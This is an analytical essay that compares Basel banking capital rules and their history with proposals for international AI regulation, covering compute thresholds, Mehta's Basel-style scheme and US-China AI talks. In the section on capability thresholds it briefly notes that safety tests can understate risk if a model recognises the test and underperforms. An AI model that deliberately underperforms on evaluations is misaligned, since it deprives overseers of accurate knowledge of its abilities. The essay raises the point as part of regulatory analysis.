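| Buffers | A further 2.5%, below which a bank must limit dividends and bonuses, and up to 2.5% more when a national authority sees a credit boom | Banks paid out money that they soon needed, and lent too freely in good years |
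| Leverage ratio | Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of all assets and commitments, whatever their riskiness | Low weights let banks borrow heavily and still report healthy ratios |
| Liquidity rules | Enough cash and easily sold assets for 30 days of stress, and stable funding for assets over a year | Banks paid for long-term assets with short-term loans that lenders refused to renew |
| Output floor | Risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of the figure under the committee's standard weights | Internal models could reduce a bank's requirement too far |

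The committee also required extra capital from systemically important banks, whose failure would damage the wider system.

In Romano's example, a bank with 1,000 dollars of mortgage securities needed 16 dollars of capital under the risk weights, but a 3% leverage ratio would require 30. However, the leverage ratio ignores risk, so a bank that must hold 3% against a safe government bond may prefer a riskier asset that pays more. The risk-weighted ratio discourages that choice, so each rule partly covers the other's weakness.

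Suppose a bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at 50 million, while the standard weights give 100 million. The output floor requires the bank to use at least 72.5% of the standard figure, or 72.5 million. At 8%, this raises its capital requirement from 4 million to 5.8 million. The bank can still benefit from a good model, but the floor limits how much it can gain from one that understates risk. The committee completed the floor in 2017, and Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) reports that the EU is still phasing it in.

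### Romano's objection: everyone makes the same mistake

Some economists and lawyers, including Romano in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), think that applying one rule worldwide is itself dangerous. If the Basel Committee underestimates the risk of an asset, banks everywhere have the same reason to buy it, and they all lose when its price falls. The same mistake by a national regulator mainly hurts that country's banks.

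Romano thinks the crisis followed this pattern. In her later paper, she points out that banks on average held more mortgage-backed securities than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds, and that their holdings were more concentrated. Those other investors did not have Basel's incentives. She also notes that foreign institutions sponsored nearly half of the $1.2 trillion in special funds that were financing such assets with short-term debt in early 2007. When prices fell, banks with similar risk models tried to sell at the same time and drove prices down further.

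Her remedy is to let countries depart from the Basel rules if their peers approve. For example, a country might replace risk weights with a simple leverage ratio and a requirement to issue a certain kind of debt. Other members would examine the proposal beforehand, monitor its effects and withdraw permission if the change increased risk to the global financial system. Regulators would learn which rules worked, and one error would be less likely to bring down banks everywhere.

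There are several replies, and Romano concedes parts of them. Bankers copy one another without any rule, because a manager who fails along with everyone else is less likely to be blamed. American supervisors could have raised capital requirements for subprime mortgages on their own, but both political parties wanted to extend home ownership. A separate American rule gave highly rated securities a low risk weight before the United States adopted Basel II. The worldwide standard was therefore not the only thing that steered banks towards these assets in the United States, where the crisis began.

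Supervisors also worry about what countries would do with more freedom. In GlobalCapital's *Financial regulation at risk of fragmenting as US deviates from Basel*, Michael Hsu, a senior American bank regulator, said that there should "absolutely" be a level playing field, and that competition between regulators was becoming more likely as memories of 2008 faded. Countries that want to attract banks have a reason to ask for lenient departures. Peer reviewers might block these, but they would have to judge whether a departure increased systemic risk. Romano herself cites a survey that found 31 different measures of systemic risk and argues that none can be trusted to predict the next crisis.

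Basel has always allowed countries to be stricter, and GlobalCapital's *What happened to the dream of consistent regulation?* reported that the United States, Britain and Switzerland had all gone beyond the international minimum. This only partly answers Romano, because if a country doubles every requirement, a mortgage still needs half the capital of a company loan, and banks still favour mortgages. A different kind of rule helps more, such as the American leverage ratio, which predated the crisis. Romano says that a simple ratio of this kind would not push banks towards the same assets. Basel III moved towards her view by adding one, although it applied the ratio to everyone.

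I find her diagnosis more convincing than her remedy.

### The numbers that AI has

AI regulation has two candidates for a comparable number. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Presumption of "systemic risk", which brings duties to evaluate the model, test it against attacks and report serious incidents |
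| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Duties to report serious incidents and, for developers with revenue above 500 million dollars, to publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers |

The companies' own frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require extra safeguards. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model. Google DeepMind has similar "critical capability levels".

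| | Capital ratio | Training compute | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider audit it? | Yes with standard weights, with difficulty for internal models | Largely, from records of chips, running time and electricity | Only with good access to the model and expert testers |
| Can one compare firms? | Roughly | Yes, if all of them count the same stages of training | Hardly, since each company writes its own definitions and chooses its own tests |
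| Does it relate to losses? | Yes, through past defaults | Loosely, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models | In principle, but there is little record of actual harm |
| Is it hard to game? | No | No | No |

Compute does best on the first two questions. If a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion operations a second, the run passes the European threshold after about two weeks and the American ones after about 145 days. An inspector could compare the developer's figure with its chip purchases and power bills, much as a bank examiner compares a loan book with the accounts.

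Like a bank that offers a 364-day credit line, a developer can stay just under a compute threshold. It might stop training early, or train a small model on the answers of a larger one. It can also let a model do more computation on each question, which improves the answers without adding to the training total. California closes one of these gaps by counting the operations that a developer uses to modify a model after its first training run. Better training methods are a bigger problem, because every year they produce the same ability from fewer operations. A fixed threshold then misses dangerous models even if nobody is trying to avoid it.

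Unlike either AI number, capital is a protection as well as a measurement. The 8 million behind a company loan absorbs the loss if the company fails, whereas a developer that reports 10²⁶ operations has set nothing aside. The compute figure only identifies which developers must do further work, so it is more like the Basel rule that decides which banks are covered (internationally active ones) than the ratio those banks must meet.

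Capability thresholds come closer to the harm that regulators care about. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But bank supervisors could look up how often mortgages had failed, and nobody has a similar record for AI-assisted biological attacks. Tests of the model stand in for that record, and they can give a falsely low result if the testers don't get the best out of the model or if it recognises the test and underperforms. An AI company can also rewrite its own framework, whereas a bank can't change its 8% minimum capital ratio. According to Mehta, Anthropic replaced its earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports in 2026.

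Romano's objection applies here too. If every government adopted the same set of tests, developers everywhere would train their models to pass them, and a danger the tests missed would go unnoticed in all countries at once. Governments could agree on a minimum set and each add tests of their own, which they would keep secret from developers.

### Mehta's translation of Basel III

The most detailed attempt to build a Basel-style measure for AI is Mehta's paper from a machine-learning conference in July 2026. It covers in-house systems, which most rules on released products don't reach. Mehta pairs six parts of Basel III with AI equivalents and notes what already exists.

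| Basel III | Proposed AI equivalent | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | More testing, auditing and restrictions for riskier systems | Nothing comparable |
| Extra rules for systemically important banks | Stricter rules for "systemically important AI institutions" | The EU's systemic-risk category |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge | Nothing |
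| Public disclosure | Compulsory publication of compute, safety results and incident counts | Some EU duties and voluntary reports |
| "Living wills", plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Parts of earlier company policies |
| Central banks' technical staff | A government unit with machine-learning experts | The British, American and EU bodies |

Mehta calculates the equivalent of risk-weighted assets by multiplying a model's training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach, meaning how many users and other systems the model could affect. In his example, an imaginary model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations has an autonomy score of 0.70 and a reach score of 0.15, which gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has disclosed only part of the information, Mehta instead uses the top of the plausible range for each score,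 0.85 and 0.25. The result rises to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the strictest category, starting at 5 × 10²⁵. This is a clever feature, because withholding information can put a developer's model in a stricter category.

A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving less weight to hours from testers who lack independence or full access.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
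|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The model falls short of the required 1,000. A third measure tests how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, and there it also falls short, scoring 0.62 against a required 0.75. The developer must therefore isolate the model from outside networks, stop it from writing to production software, freeze its expansion and pay for independent tests.

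The discounts don't prevent gaming. The developer in the example could reach 1,000 by having its own staff work about 1,370 more hours, without giving any outsider access to the model. Mehta suggests giving less credit for repeated tests of the same weakness, which would help. He also borrows from the output floor, proposing that developers calculate their scores both by their own method and from a standard table. Auditors could then check how developers had assigned the scores.

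Mehta's Capability Surge Index is an industry-wide warning indicator. Its Basel counterpart is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending, relative to the size of the economy, has risen above its long-term trend. The gap gives officials a common but non-binding starting point for setting the countercyclical buffer. Mehta's index would track how fast the combined compute-based score of the largest developers is growing. Officials would also watch how quickly models improve on standard tasks and whether any had crossed a danger threshold announced in advance. They would then decide whether to tighten controls and explain the decision in public.

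The index's main component is flawed because Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most advanced system in the industry at the time. If the leading developer's system scores 1 for autonomy and a rival's scores 0.7, they will still score 1 and 0.7 after both become twice as autonomous. Unless training compute also grows, the combined score stays the same during the kind of surge it is meant to detect, and officials would have to rely on the other two signals. A fixed scale would solve this, though someone would have to define it.

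The paper offers no empirical evidence that its proposals would work. Mehta ran no experiments, used no developer's data and describes his thresholds as illustrative. He proposes testing the system with simulated emergencies, such as an employee stealing a model, and measuring how quickly people respond. He acknowledges that the comparison with banking is limited, because AI has no balance sheet whose two sides must match, no market that continually prices a developer's risk, and no central bank that can step in after a failure. He also accepts that critics could say the ratios look rigorous but give false assurance, and answers that pilots should calibrate the measures and show which ones fail.

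The committee's 1988 weights were crude too, and it admitted setting them by "broad-brush judgements". But it had run preliminary tests of the framework before fixing the ratio at 8%, and its members knew from experience which kinds of loan went bad. A similar pilot for AI would need data from several developers on the same systems, calculated in the same way, and a record of incidents to compare with the scores.

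## How market power produced the 1988 accord

By the early 1980s the members of the Basel Committee agreed that the decline in their banks' capital was dangerous, but they could not agree on a common rule. They did so only after the United States and Britain wrote a rule for themselves in January 1987 and other governments realised that their banks might have to meet it to do business in New York and London.

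### Congress wants something in return

In August 1982 Mexico ran out of money to pay its foreign debts, and much of Latin America soon followed. The nine largest American banks had lent developing countries nearly three times their own capital, according to a later count by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Losing about a third of that money would have wiped out the banks' combined capital.

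The Reagan administration asked Congress for another $8.4 billion for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtor countries. Many members saw this as a rescue for careless banks. Congress approved the money in November 1983 but attached the International Lending Supervision Act, which required regulators to set minimum capital levels for banks. The act also gave regulators firm power to enforce those levels, which had been in doubt since a federal appeals court threw out a capital order against a small Texas bank earlier that year. Finally, it directed the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital.

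That last provision responded to the banks' complaint that a stricter American rule would hand business to Japanese rivals. Japanese banks did operate with much thinner capital. They owned large stakes in other Japanese companies, recorded at their original purchase price, and depositors assumed that the finance ministry would never let a big bank fail. Their share of international bank lending rose from roughly a sixth in 1983 to more than a third in 1988. Cheap domestic savings and a rising yen probably explain much of that growth, but thin capital was the only advantage American bankers could ask Washington to address.

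### Three years of talks, then a deal for two

Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker took the matter to the Group of Ten governors in 1984, and the Basel Committee began comparing its members' capital rules. American regulators measured capital against a bank's total assets, while Britain and some continental countries already weighted assets by risk. West Germany wanted to count little as capital besides shareholders' money and published reserves, while Japan wanted to include the unrealised gains on its banks' shareholdings. France had nationalised most of its large banks, and investors expected the state to support them regardless of how much capital they held.

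The committee works by consensus, so a country whose banks gained from the existing situation could delay agreement by prolonging the talks. By 1986 the members understood one another's capital ratios much better but had no common minimum.

In January 1986 the American regulators proposed a risk-weighted ratio, which brought them close to the British method. That autumn Volcker and Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the governor of the Bank of England, decided to work out a joint standard without waiting for other countries, and their agencies published it in January 1987. It had one definition of capital and five risk weights between 0 and 100%, and it counted promises to lend as well as loans. It did not yet set a minimum ratio.

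Foreign banks had more reason to worry about the agreement than American or British ones. The Federal Reserve had to approve any foreign bank's purchase of an American bank and could consider the buyer's capital in its decision. The Bank of England authorised banks in London. Japanese banks were expanding in both places, and a joint standard gave the two authorities a shared reason to turn them down. Neither authority published an ultimatum, and scholars still disagree about how explicitly they made the threat in private.

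### How Japan came in

Even an unspoken threat to shut foreign banks out of New York and London could work. Suppose a country's banks earn $3 billion a year abroad, $2 billion of it in those two cities, and that meeting a stricter capital rule would cost them $1 billion a year. They would lose less by complying than by being shut out.

| | Keep thin capital | Adopt the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the threat | 3 billion | 2 billion |
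| After the threat | 1 billion | 2 billion |

The country refuses the rule until it is threatened, then accepts it, even though this leaves the country worse off than before the threat. An observer who saw only the signature might mistake this for ordinary cooperation.

Japanese officials negotiated with the Americans and the British through much of 1987, mainly over how much of their gains on shares banks could count as capital. Japan's finance ministry had allowed its international banks to count 70% under a 1986 guideline, and the three countries settled on 45%. Once Japan had joined, the remaining committee members faced a standard that already covered the world's three main financial centres. They could still influence the details, and the accord's two tiers of capital were a compromise between the stricter German view and looser ones. The governors approved the accord in July 1988 and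 gave banks an interim target of 7.25% for the end of 1990.

### Four explanations

Political scientists have argued about these events ever since. Ethan Kapstein argues in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989) that each supervisor wanted safer banks but would put his own banks at a disadvantage by acting alone. The debt crisis and years of meetings in Basel persuaded the members that capital was the right thing to regulate, and a common standard let them act together. Kapstein also gives the American-British agreement an important role, so he does not claim that shared understanding was enough.

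In *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue that the accord moved income from Japanese banks to American ones rather than producing a shared gain. In their account, American politicians had to satisfy both voters who were angry about the bank rescue and banks that opposed costly rules, and they could do so if foreign competitors bore part of the cost. Japan accepted because the threat to its market access had removed the option of keeping the status quo (see the table above).

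Beth Simmons argues in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) that a dominant financial centre as large as the United States finds it easier to change other countries' incentives than to change its own preferred rule. The outcome then depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule and whether the centre suffers if they don't. In her account, countries did gain by copying bank capital rules, because other banks and investors prefer to deal with a well-capitalised bank. Where countries do not gain by copying, as with rules against money laundering, the centre has to apply more political pressure.

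David Singer's *Regulating Capital* (2007) focuses on the pressures facing the regulator. An agency such as the Federal Reserve has to keep the legislature from stepping in after a crisis, but it also has to keep its banks competitive, because otherwise they will complain to the same legislature. Usually a domestic rule can do both. When a crisis and strong foreign competition coincide, no domestic rule can, so the agency looks for an international one.

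Some evidence helps to separate these accounts.

- **Timing.** The same officials, with much the same knowledge, failed to agree from 1984 to 1986 and then settled within about a year of the American-British deal. This is hard to explain by shared understanding alone.
- **Japan's own policy.** The finance ministry had tightened its guideline before January 1987, which suggests that it saw some value in thicker capital. That favours Kapstein.
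- **Share prices.** John Wagster, a finance scholar, studied how bank shares reacted to 13 announcements about the accord. In a 1996 paper he found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32%, while banks in the other countries he studied showed no clear effect. If the accord was meant to take money from Japanese banks, investors didn't expect it to succeed.
- **Securities firms.** In 1992 talks on a similar capital rule for securities firms collapsed when the American regulator refused to accept a lower standard than its own. Many of the same countries took part. American securities firms were doing well and Congress was not pressing for a change, which fits Singer's account, and the talks could not succeed without the dominant centre, which fits Simmons's.

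Oatley and Nabors can reply to Wagster that they explain what American politicians wanted, regardless of the accord's later effects. Tokyo's stock market was also booming in 1988, so the 45% allowance was worth far more than it would have been a few years later. Japanese share prices fell by almost 40% in 1990, and Japanese banks were left short of capital even with the allowance.

The accounts mostly explain different steps, so they conflict less than the debate suggests. Singer gives the most convincing explanation of why Washington wanted an international rule. The timing suggests that the threat moved Japan to agree when it did, though share prices don't show whether Japanese banks lost as a result. Kapstein helps explain how the committee finished the text so quickly afterwards, since it had already done most of the technical work.

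All four depend on the fact that banks lending across borders in the 1980s needed dollars. They made their dollar payments through New York, and London was the largest market for dollar deposits outside the United States. The American and British governments therefore controlled international banks' access to dollars. If Washington had acted alone, Japanese banks could have moved some of their business to London, so the British signature made the threat much more credible.

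### American power over AI

In some ways the United States has a stronger position in AI than it had in banking. Most of the leading developers are American, as are Nvidia, which designs most of the chips they use, and the largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power. But Washington needs partners to manufacture the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A few allies could play the part that London played in 1987.

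The American government already uses this power against China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one Chinese buyers could get with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Companies headquartered outside the United States now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

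These controls differ from the threat of 1987, which let a Japanese bank keep its access to New York by raising more capital. A Chinese developer can't get better chips by testing its models more carefully, because Washington wants to keep China behind and has set no safety condition that would lift the restriction. Controls could be made conditional, for example through a licence for a data centre in Malaysia that required the operator to report very large training runs and to rent computing power only to developers who test for dangerous abilities. Such rules could reach developers in many countries, including Chinese ones that rent abroad.

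A government also loses this kind of influence when it cuts off access. It can then offer to restore access but can no longer threaten to remove it, and the excluded country has a strong reason to find a substitute. Bessent noted that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was "probably many years behind". The United States may still have something to bargain with, since HeadTopics also reports that Trump suggested selling China Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years. UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政* reported that on 1 December the Chinese Commerce Ministry listed the limits on remote computing among American attempts to suppress China's AI industry.

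China is also harder to shut out of the market for AI products than Japan was to shut out of banking. A foreign bank needs continuing permission to run a branch in New York, but many Chinese developers publish their models as open weights, files anyone can download and run on their own computers. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column by a defence and technology adviser, points out that such models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. No government can withdraw a file that thousands of companies have copied. Washington could forbid American firms to use the models, but that would do little to a developer whose customers are in Jakarta or Nairobi.

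A club of Western governments might still be worth having, since it would cover most of the leading developers. But its members, like American banks in 1983, would face a large competitor not bound by the same rule. The Indian Express column warns that such a club could prompt China to build a rival bloc with its own standards.

### Whether developers want a common floor

American banks fought higher capital requirements, and when they saw that they would lose, they asked Washington to impose the same requirements on their rivals. Some AI developers, by contrast, have asked for rules before Congress has imposed any.

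In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed him. Amodei and Altman later wrote in essays that their companies had slowed internal development, which Altman said had significantly hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Amodei now proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI* relays these details from the South China Morning Post. Much like a bank under a strict national rule, a company that slows down while its rivals don't has a commercial reason to want the same limits applied to everyone.

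The difference is that the banks faced a law and the developers mostly face their own promises. After the Security Council meeting in September, Trump presented a voluntary accord with technology companies, which pledged to monitor their models internally, accept outside auditors and give independent board members oversight. A developer that finds its restraint too expensive can drop it, and then has less need of a foreign agreement. State laws and the European Union's AI Act do bind developers, but neither creates the federal pressure that sent Volcker to Basel. Some members of Congress want it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and said that it can't wait until 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

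In Singer's terms, the United States has the industry's complaint but no regulator to act on it. No official faces competing demands from Congress and the companies, though the American AI Security Act would change that if it passed.

Chinese experts make an argument about AI similar to the one Oatley and Nabors make about the accord. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee for AI, told the same meeting that "development is paramount". They may be protecting Chinese industry, but the suspicion of vested interests is reasonable, because a limit on the pace of AI development that applied to everyone from the same date would favor whoever was ahead at the time.

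### The Security Council and the twenty countries

Amodei and Altman warned the UN Security Council in September about the dangers of AI. In the same chamber, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. But he also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that "we have to be careful".

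Kratsios's objection to central control rules out a body with authority over American companies, though not obviously one like the Basel Committee, whose 1988 accord involved no such control. But the administration also dislikes binding rules at home, and a network of officials has little to agree on if its most important member does not intend to regulate.

Around the same time, twenty countries and the European Union called for humans to keep control of AI, possibly through a global oversight body. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China and India did not sign.

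Most of these countries resemble the smaller members of the Group of Ten before 1987, who could discuss a capital rule but could not make Japan adopt it. The main exception is the European Union, which can make access to its market conditional on compliance with its AI Act and has ASML in a member state, the Netherlands. Using market access or ASML to enforce a global standard would probably mean a confrontation with Washington, and the call for human control does not require one.

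The Indian Express column cites the history of cybersecurity rules as a warning. A UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and by 2015 had produced 11 voluntary norms, including one that states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure. The next round of talks failed, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival groups, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. Both groups reaffirmed the norms in 2021, but the norms are still not binding. The column argues that the middle powers should design an arrangement that the United States and China can join later. In banking, the powerful countries wrote the rule and the others joined afterwards. Reversing that order would give the United States and China a text they had no part in writing and no pressing reason to accept.

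### The American-Chinese dialogue

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to talk directly. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to new discussions on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Officials held the first in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement reported in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

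Days later, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November 2026".

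The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he hoped the United States and China would use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in control. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the next session for the 27th and were settling the agenda and participants.

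Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese account was more general, saying that Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

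There is no public sign that the session planned for 27 November took place. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described it as due that month and suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. In early December the South China Morning Post, as relayed by The Free Press Journal, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear and said that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. The session may have happened quietly, but neither government is known to have announced a result. The military understanding came from the two presidents and concerns weapons and operations, which a Basel-style standard for developers would not cover.

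The dialogue has one advantage over the Basel Committee. Verdier complained that bank supervisors in regulatory networks can bargain only over bank supervision. Bessent and He also negotiate over tariffs and farm goods, so in principle one side could trade looser chip controls for a commitment on testing. The danger is that disputes elsewhere in the relationship could block progress on AI safety. The American chip rule took effect on the day the presidents met, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

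Beijing has its own reasons to want an agreement. In September China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the country's political system (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). American officials are unlikely to share that concern. But both governments worry about cyberattacks and about systems that escape control, and Gong proposed in Hong Kong that they begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each side must report. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

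## How non-binding texts become national law

The 1988 accord did not require any bank to raise capital until countries had turned it into domestic rules. The liquidity coverage ratio, the committee's 30-day liquidity rule, shows how three legal systems do this. American regulators later exempted some large banks from the ratio, and one of those banks later failed.

### One liquidity rule, three legal routes

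The European Union adopts Basel standards through regulations, which apply directly to banks in every member state, and directives, which set results that each state must achieve through its own law. The Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013 contains the ratios and risk weights, and a companion directive deals mainly with licensing, buffers and supervisors' powers. The European Parliament and the member governments voted on both. For liquidity, however, they agreed only on the general duty and told the European Commission to write the details, which it did in October 2014. Parliament could have objected to the Commission's text but did not have to approve it.

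In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies adopted the liquidity ratio without a vote in Congress. They published a draft in late 2013, took comments and issued the final rule in September 2014. They relied on existing law, chiefly the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which directed the Federal Reserve to set liquidity requirements for large banks. For capital rules, they can also use the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, which Congress attached to its funding for the IMF.

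Britain applied the EU version until it left the EU. Parliament then passed the Financial Services Act 2021, which lets the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, put Basel standards into its rulebook. The liquidity rule moved into the rulebook in January 2022. The authority must consult and explain its choices, but MPs do not vote on each standard.

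When a legislature lets a supervisor set minimum capital for banks, the supervisor can adopt later Basel standards without a new law. India's central bank did this with its latest rules on market risk, the risk of losses when prices move. It published a draft in February 2023 and final directions in September 2026, which banks must follow from April 2027, according to The Tribune's *RBI issues final Basel III market risk capital rules for banks* (2026). Even without a parliamentary vote, moving from draft to final rules took more than three and a half years.

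Some standards still need legislation. The EU wrote the risk weights into a regulation, so only another regulation can change most of them. In October 2021 the Commission proposed a law to implement the last part of Basel III, and Parliament and the member governments adopted it in May 2024. Most of it took effect in January 2025, but the Commission used a power in the law to postpone the market-risk section. A country may also need legislation if its supervisor lacks a power that a standard requires, such as raising every bank's capital requirement during a credit boom.

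Politicians can still influence rules that regulators make under delegated power. A US proposal on the last part of Basel III failed after 2023 because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026). US banking regulators began again in March 2026 with more than 1,500 pages of proposals, which set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

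### How far the members have got

The committee publishes its members' progress every year. The last part of Basel III, which includes the output floor, was due to take effect by 1 January 2023. The figures below, from Basel Committee (2025, 2026), leave out Russia, which has not updated its progress since 2021.

| Share of members with the rules in force | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
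| All the final standards | More than 40% | 47% |
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | Around 80% | Around 85% |
| Market risk | Nearly 40% | More than 40% |

More than three and a half years after the deadline, fewer than half of the members had finished implementing the standards. Three quarters had published all their rules, and nearly all had told banks to comply by April 2027. The count depends on what is included. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* (2025) put full implementation at about a third for September 2025, and found that seven jurisdictions had not drafted rules for at least one of eight revised standards.

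The countries that wrote the Basel standards promised to adopt them on time. They have often been late, but they have a much better record of eventually writing the standards, which have no legal force, into national law. They have been slowest to adopt the market risk rules, because these fall most heavily on banks with big trading businesses and no large financial centre wants its own banks to go first.

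### Pressure from outside

Countries outside the committee have made no commitment to adopt its standards, yet many do. One reason is that their banks borrow abroad. A foreign lender can't inspect a bank in Accra or Tbilisi, so it looks at the bank's capital ratio and credit rating, which are easier to interpret when the bank follows familiar rules. In November 2026 the rating agency Fitch compared how Türkiye, Georgia and Kazakhstan were adopting Basel III (Trend, *Fitch reveals Basel III rollout progress in Türkiye, Georgia, Kazakhstan*, 2026). Georgia's framework already followed the standard closely. Kazakhstan was adapting it piece by piece, and Türkiye, a committee member, was not expected to start on the final standards until 2027. Late adoption doesn't necessarily mean looser requirements, since Turkish banks face a 12% capital target from their regulator, against Basel's 8%.

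Officials also adopt the standards to improve their country's standing with foreign investors and banks. Research from the Global Solutions Initiative describes leaders in Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya who favoured Basel II and III partly as a signal to foreign investors. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) describes a more urgent case in Iran, where the central bank governor adopted international standards to persuade foreign banks that it was safe to deal with Iranian ones again.

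Supervisors can also make a foreign bank's license depend on how the bank is supervised at home. Under a 1991 law, the Federal Reserve generally cannot let a foreign bank open an American branch unless it finds that the bank's home authority supervises the whole group on a consolidated basis. A government that wants its banks in New York therefore has to bring its supervision up to that standard. In 2007, China Merchants Bank became the first mainland Chinese bank to win approval for a branch under that law.

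The IMF and the World Bank examine countries' financial systems and often grade their supervision against the Basel Core Principles, a separate committee text on what a competent supervisor should be able to do. A bad grade can put off investors, and the IMF can make reform a condition of a loan. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the G7 asked the two institutions to spread financial standards around the world, according to *Governing Finance* (Walter 2008).

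### The committee grades its members

The committee publishes peer reviews of its own members. Officials from other countries compare a member's rules with the standard, discuss the differences with its authorities and award one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. In December 2025 Britain received "largely compliant" for its rules on stable funding and large exposures (Crowdfund Insider, *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio*, 2025). The FSB runs separate peer reviews.

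Publishing the reviews prompts countries to change their rules. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, an article on the committee's follow-up work, counted 98 flaws in members' rules, 32 of them material, and reported that authorities had dealt with most. But a member can also accept a bad grade and keep the rule at fault, as the EU did. In 2014 the reviewers found the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant, partly because banks did not have to hold capital against the risk that ordinary companies would become less able to pay what they owed on derivatives contracts. The EU kept that exemption when it revised the law ten years later.

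Banks dispute the method too. The ABA Banking Journal, published by the American Bankers Association, argues that reviewers mark the United States down for technical deviations even though several American rules require more capital than Basel does. It argues that the grade should reflect the total capital a country requires. That would be fairer to strict countries, but a high total can hide a gap in one area.

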